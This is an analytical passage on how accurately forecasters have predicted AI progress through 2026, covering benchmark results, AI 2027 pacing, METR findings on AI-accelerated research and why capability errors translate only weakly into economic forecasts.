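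Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article describes this timescale as unusually short even among people who fear the worst, most of whom expect extreme risks to be a few years away. It also notes that this group is small and that many people dispute its premises.

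### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year early. Both of his forecasts were more optimistic than most.

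AI's progress in mathematics has surprised forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

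Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, while company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, but not by much. The AI Futures Project first judged that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, and later at about 75%. Todd gives a range of 70–90%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and predicted a superhuman programmer 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 90%, around late May 2027. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Todd's figure for Anthropic.

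Forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development have probably been too low as well. METR's staff and Greenblatt expected a smaller acceleration at Anthropic than METR found. In another METR survey, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling at one company by October 2026 makes 8% look low, though it doesn't settle the question.

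thezvi argues that people who changed their minds sharply after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing much the same thing. It's a fair criticism of anyone who keeps revising in the same direction. The AI Futures Project hasn't, however. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its December 2025 revision, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it expected a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. By April 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Swings of a year or more within a few months suggest that even careful forecasts in this field are fragile.

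Some near-term forecasts have failed or are about to be tested. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September, and only one of those had come true. The anonymous editor chose the "loudest" predictions, so this isn't a fair sample of forecasters. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, now only months away, using the author's own, more precise definition of the term.

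### Whether the same errors apply to the economy

Todd's results only partly support the argument that experts are probably underestimating AI's economic effects because they have repeatedly underestimated AI. The same forecasters who expected AI's progress in mathematics to take years longer than it did were right that AI wouldn't have a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters' errors were smaller for quantities closer to the economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that about five months early. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecasts for GDP and employment had no visible error. The one successful prediction in the ledger also concerned a test score, a gold-medal result at the International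 Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the failed predictions concerned work, including those that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Forecasters who were right about GDP deserve only limited credit, though. National output rarely changes suddenly, so almost anyone who predicted another ordinary year or two would have been right. The same forecast would have looked just as accurate shortly before a real transformation.

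Under the bottleneck formula, an error about AI's abilities affects an economic forecast more when AI speeds up a larger share of the work. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to make some work twice as fast, and it actually makes it 20 times as fast. If that work is 20% of the total, the forecaster expects everything to go 1.11 times as fast, and the true figure is 1.23. A tenfold error about the technology produces an error of about 11% about the economy. If the work is 95% of the total, the forecaster expects everything to go 1.9 times as fast, and the true figure is 10.3.

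Forecasters' past errors on benchmarks are therefore more relevant to forecasts of AI research, where agents already take part in most of the work, than to forecasts of GDP. They would become relevant to GDP if agents spread to the steps that now hold other work back. Neither test scores nor revenue measures how much of the economy's work agents have yet to reach. The Census Bureau and McKinsey ask firms whether they use AI, but it would be more useful here to ask which steps of a job still take as long as they did before.
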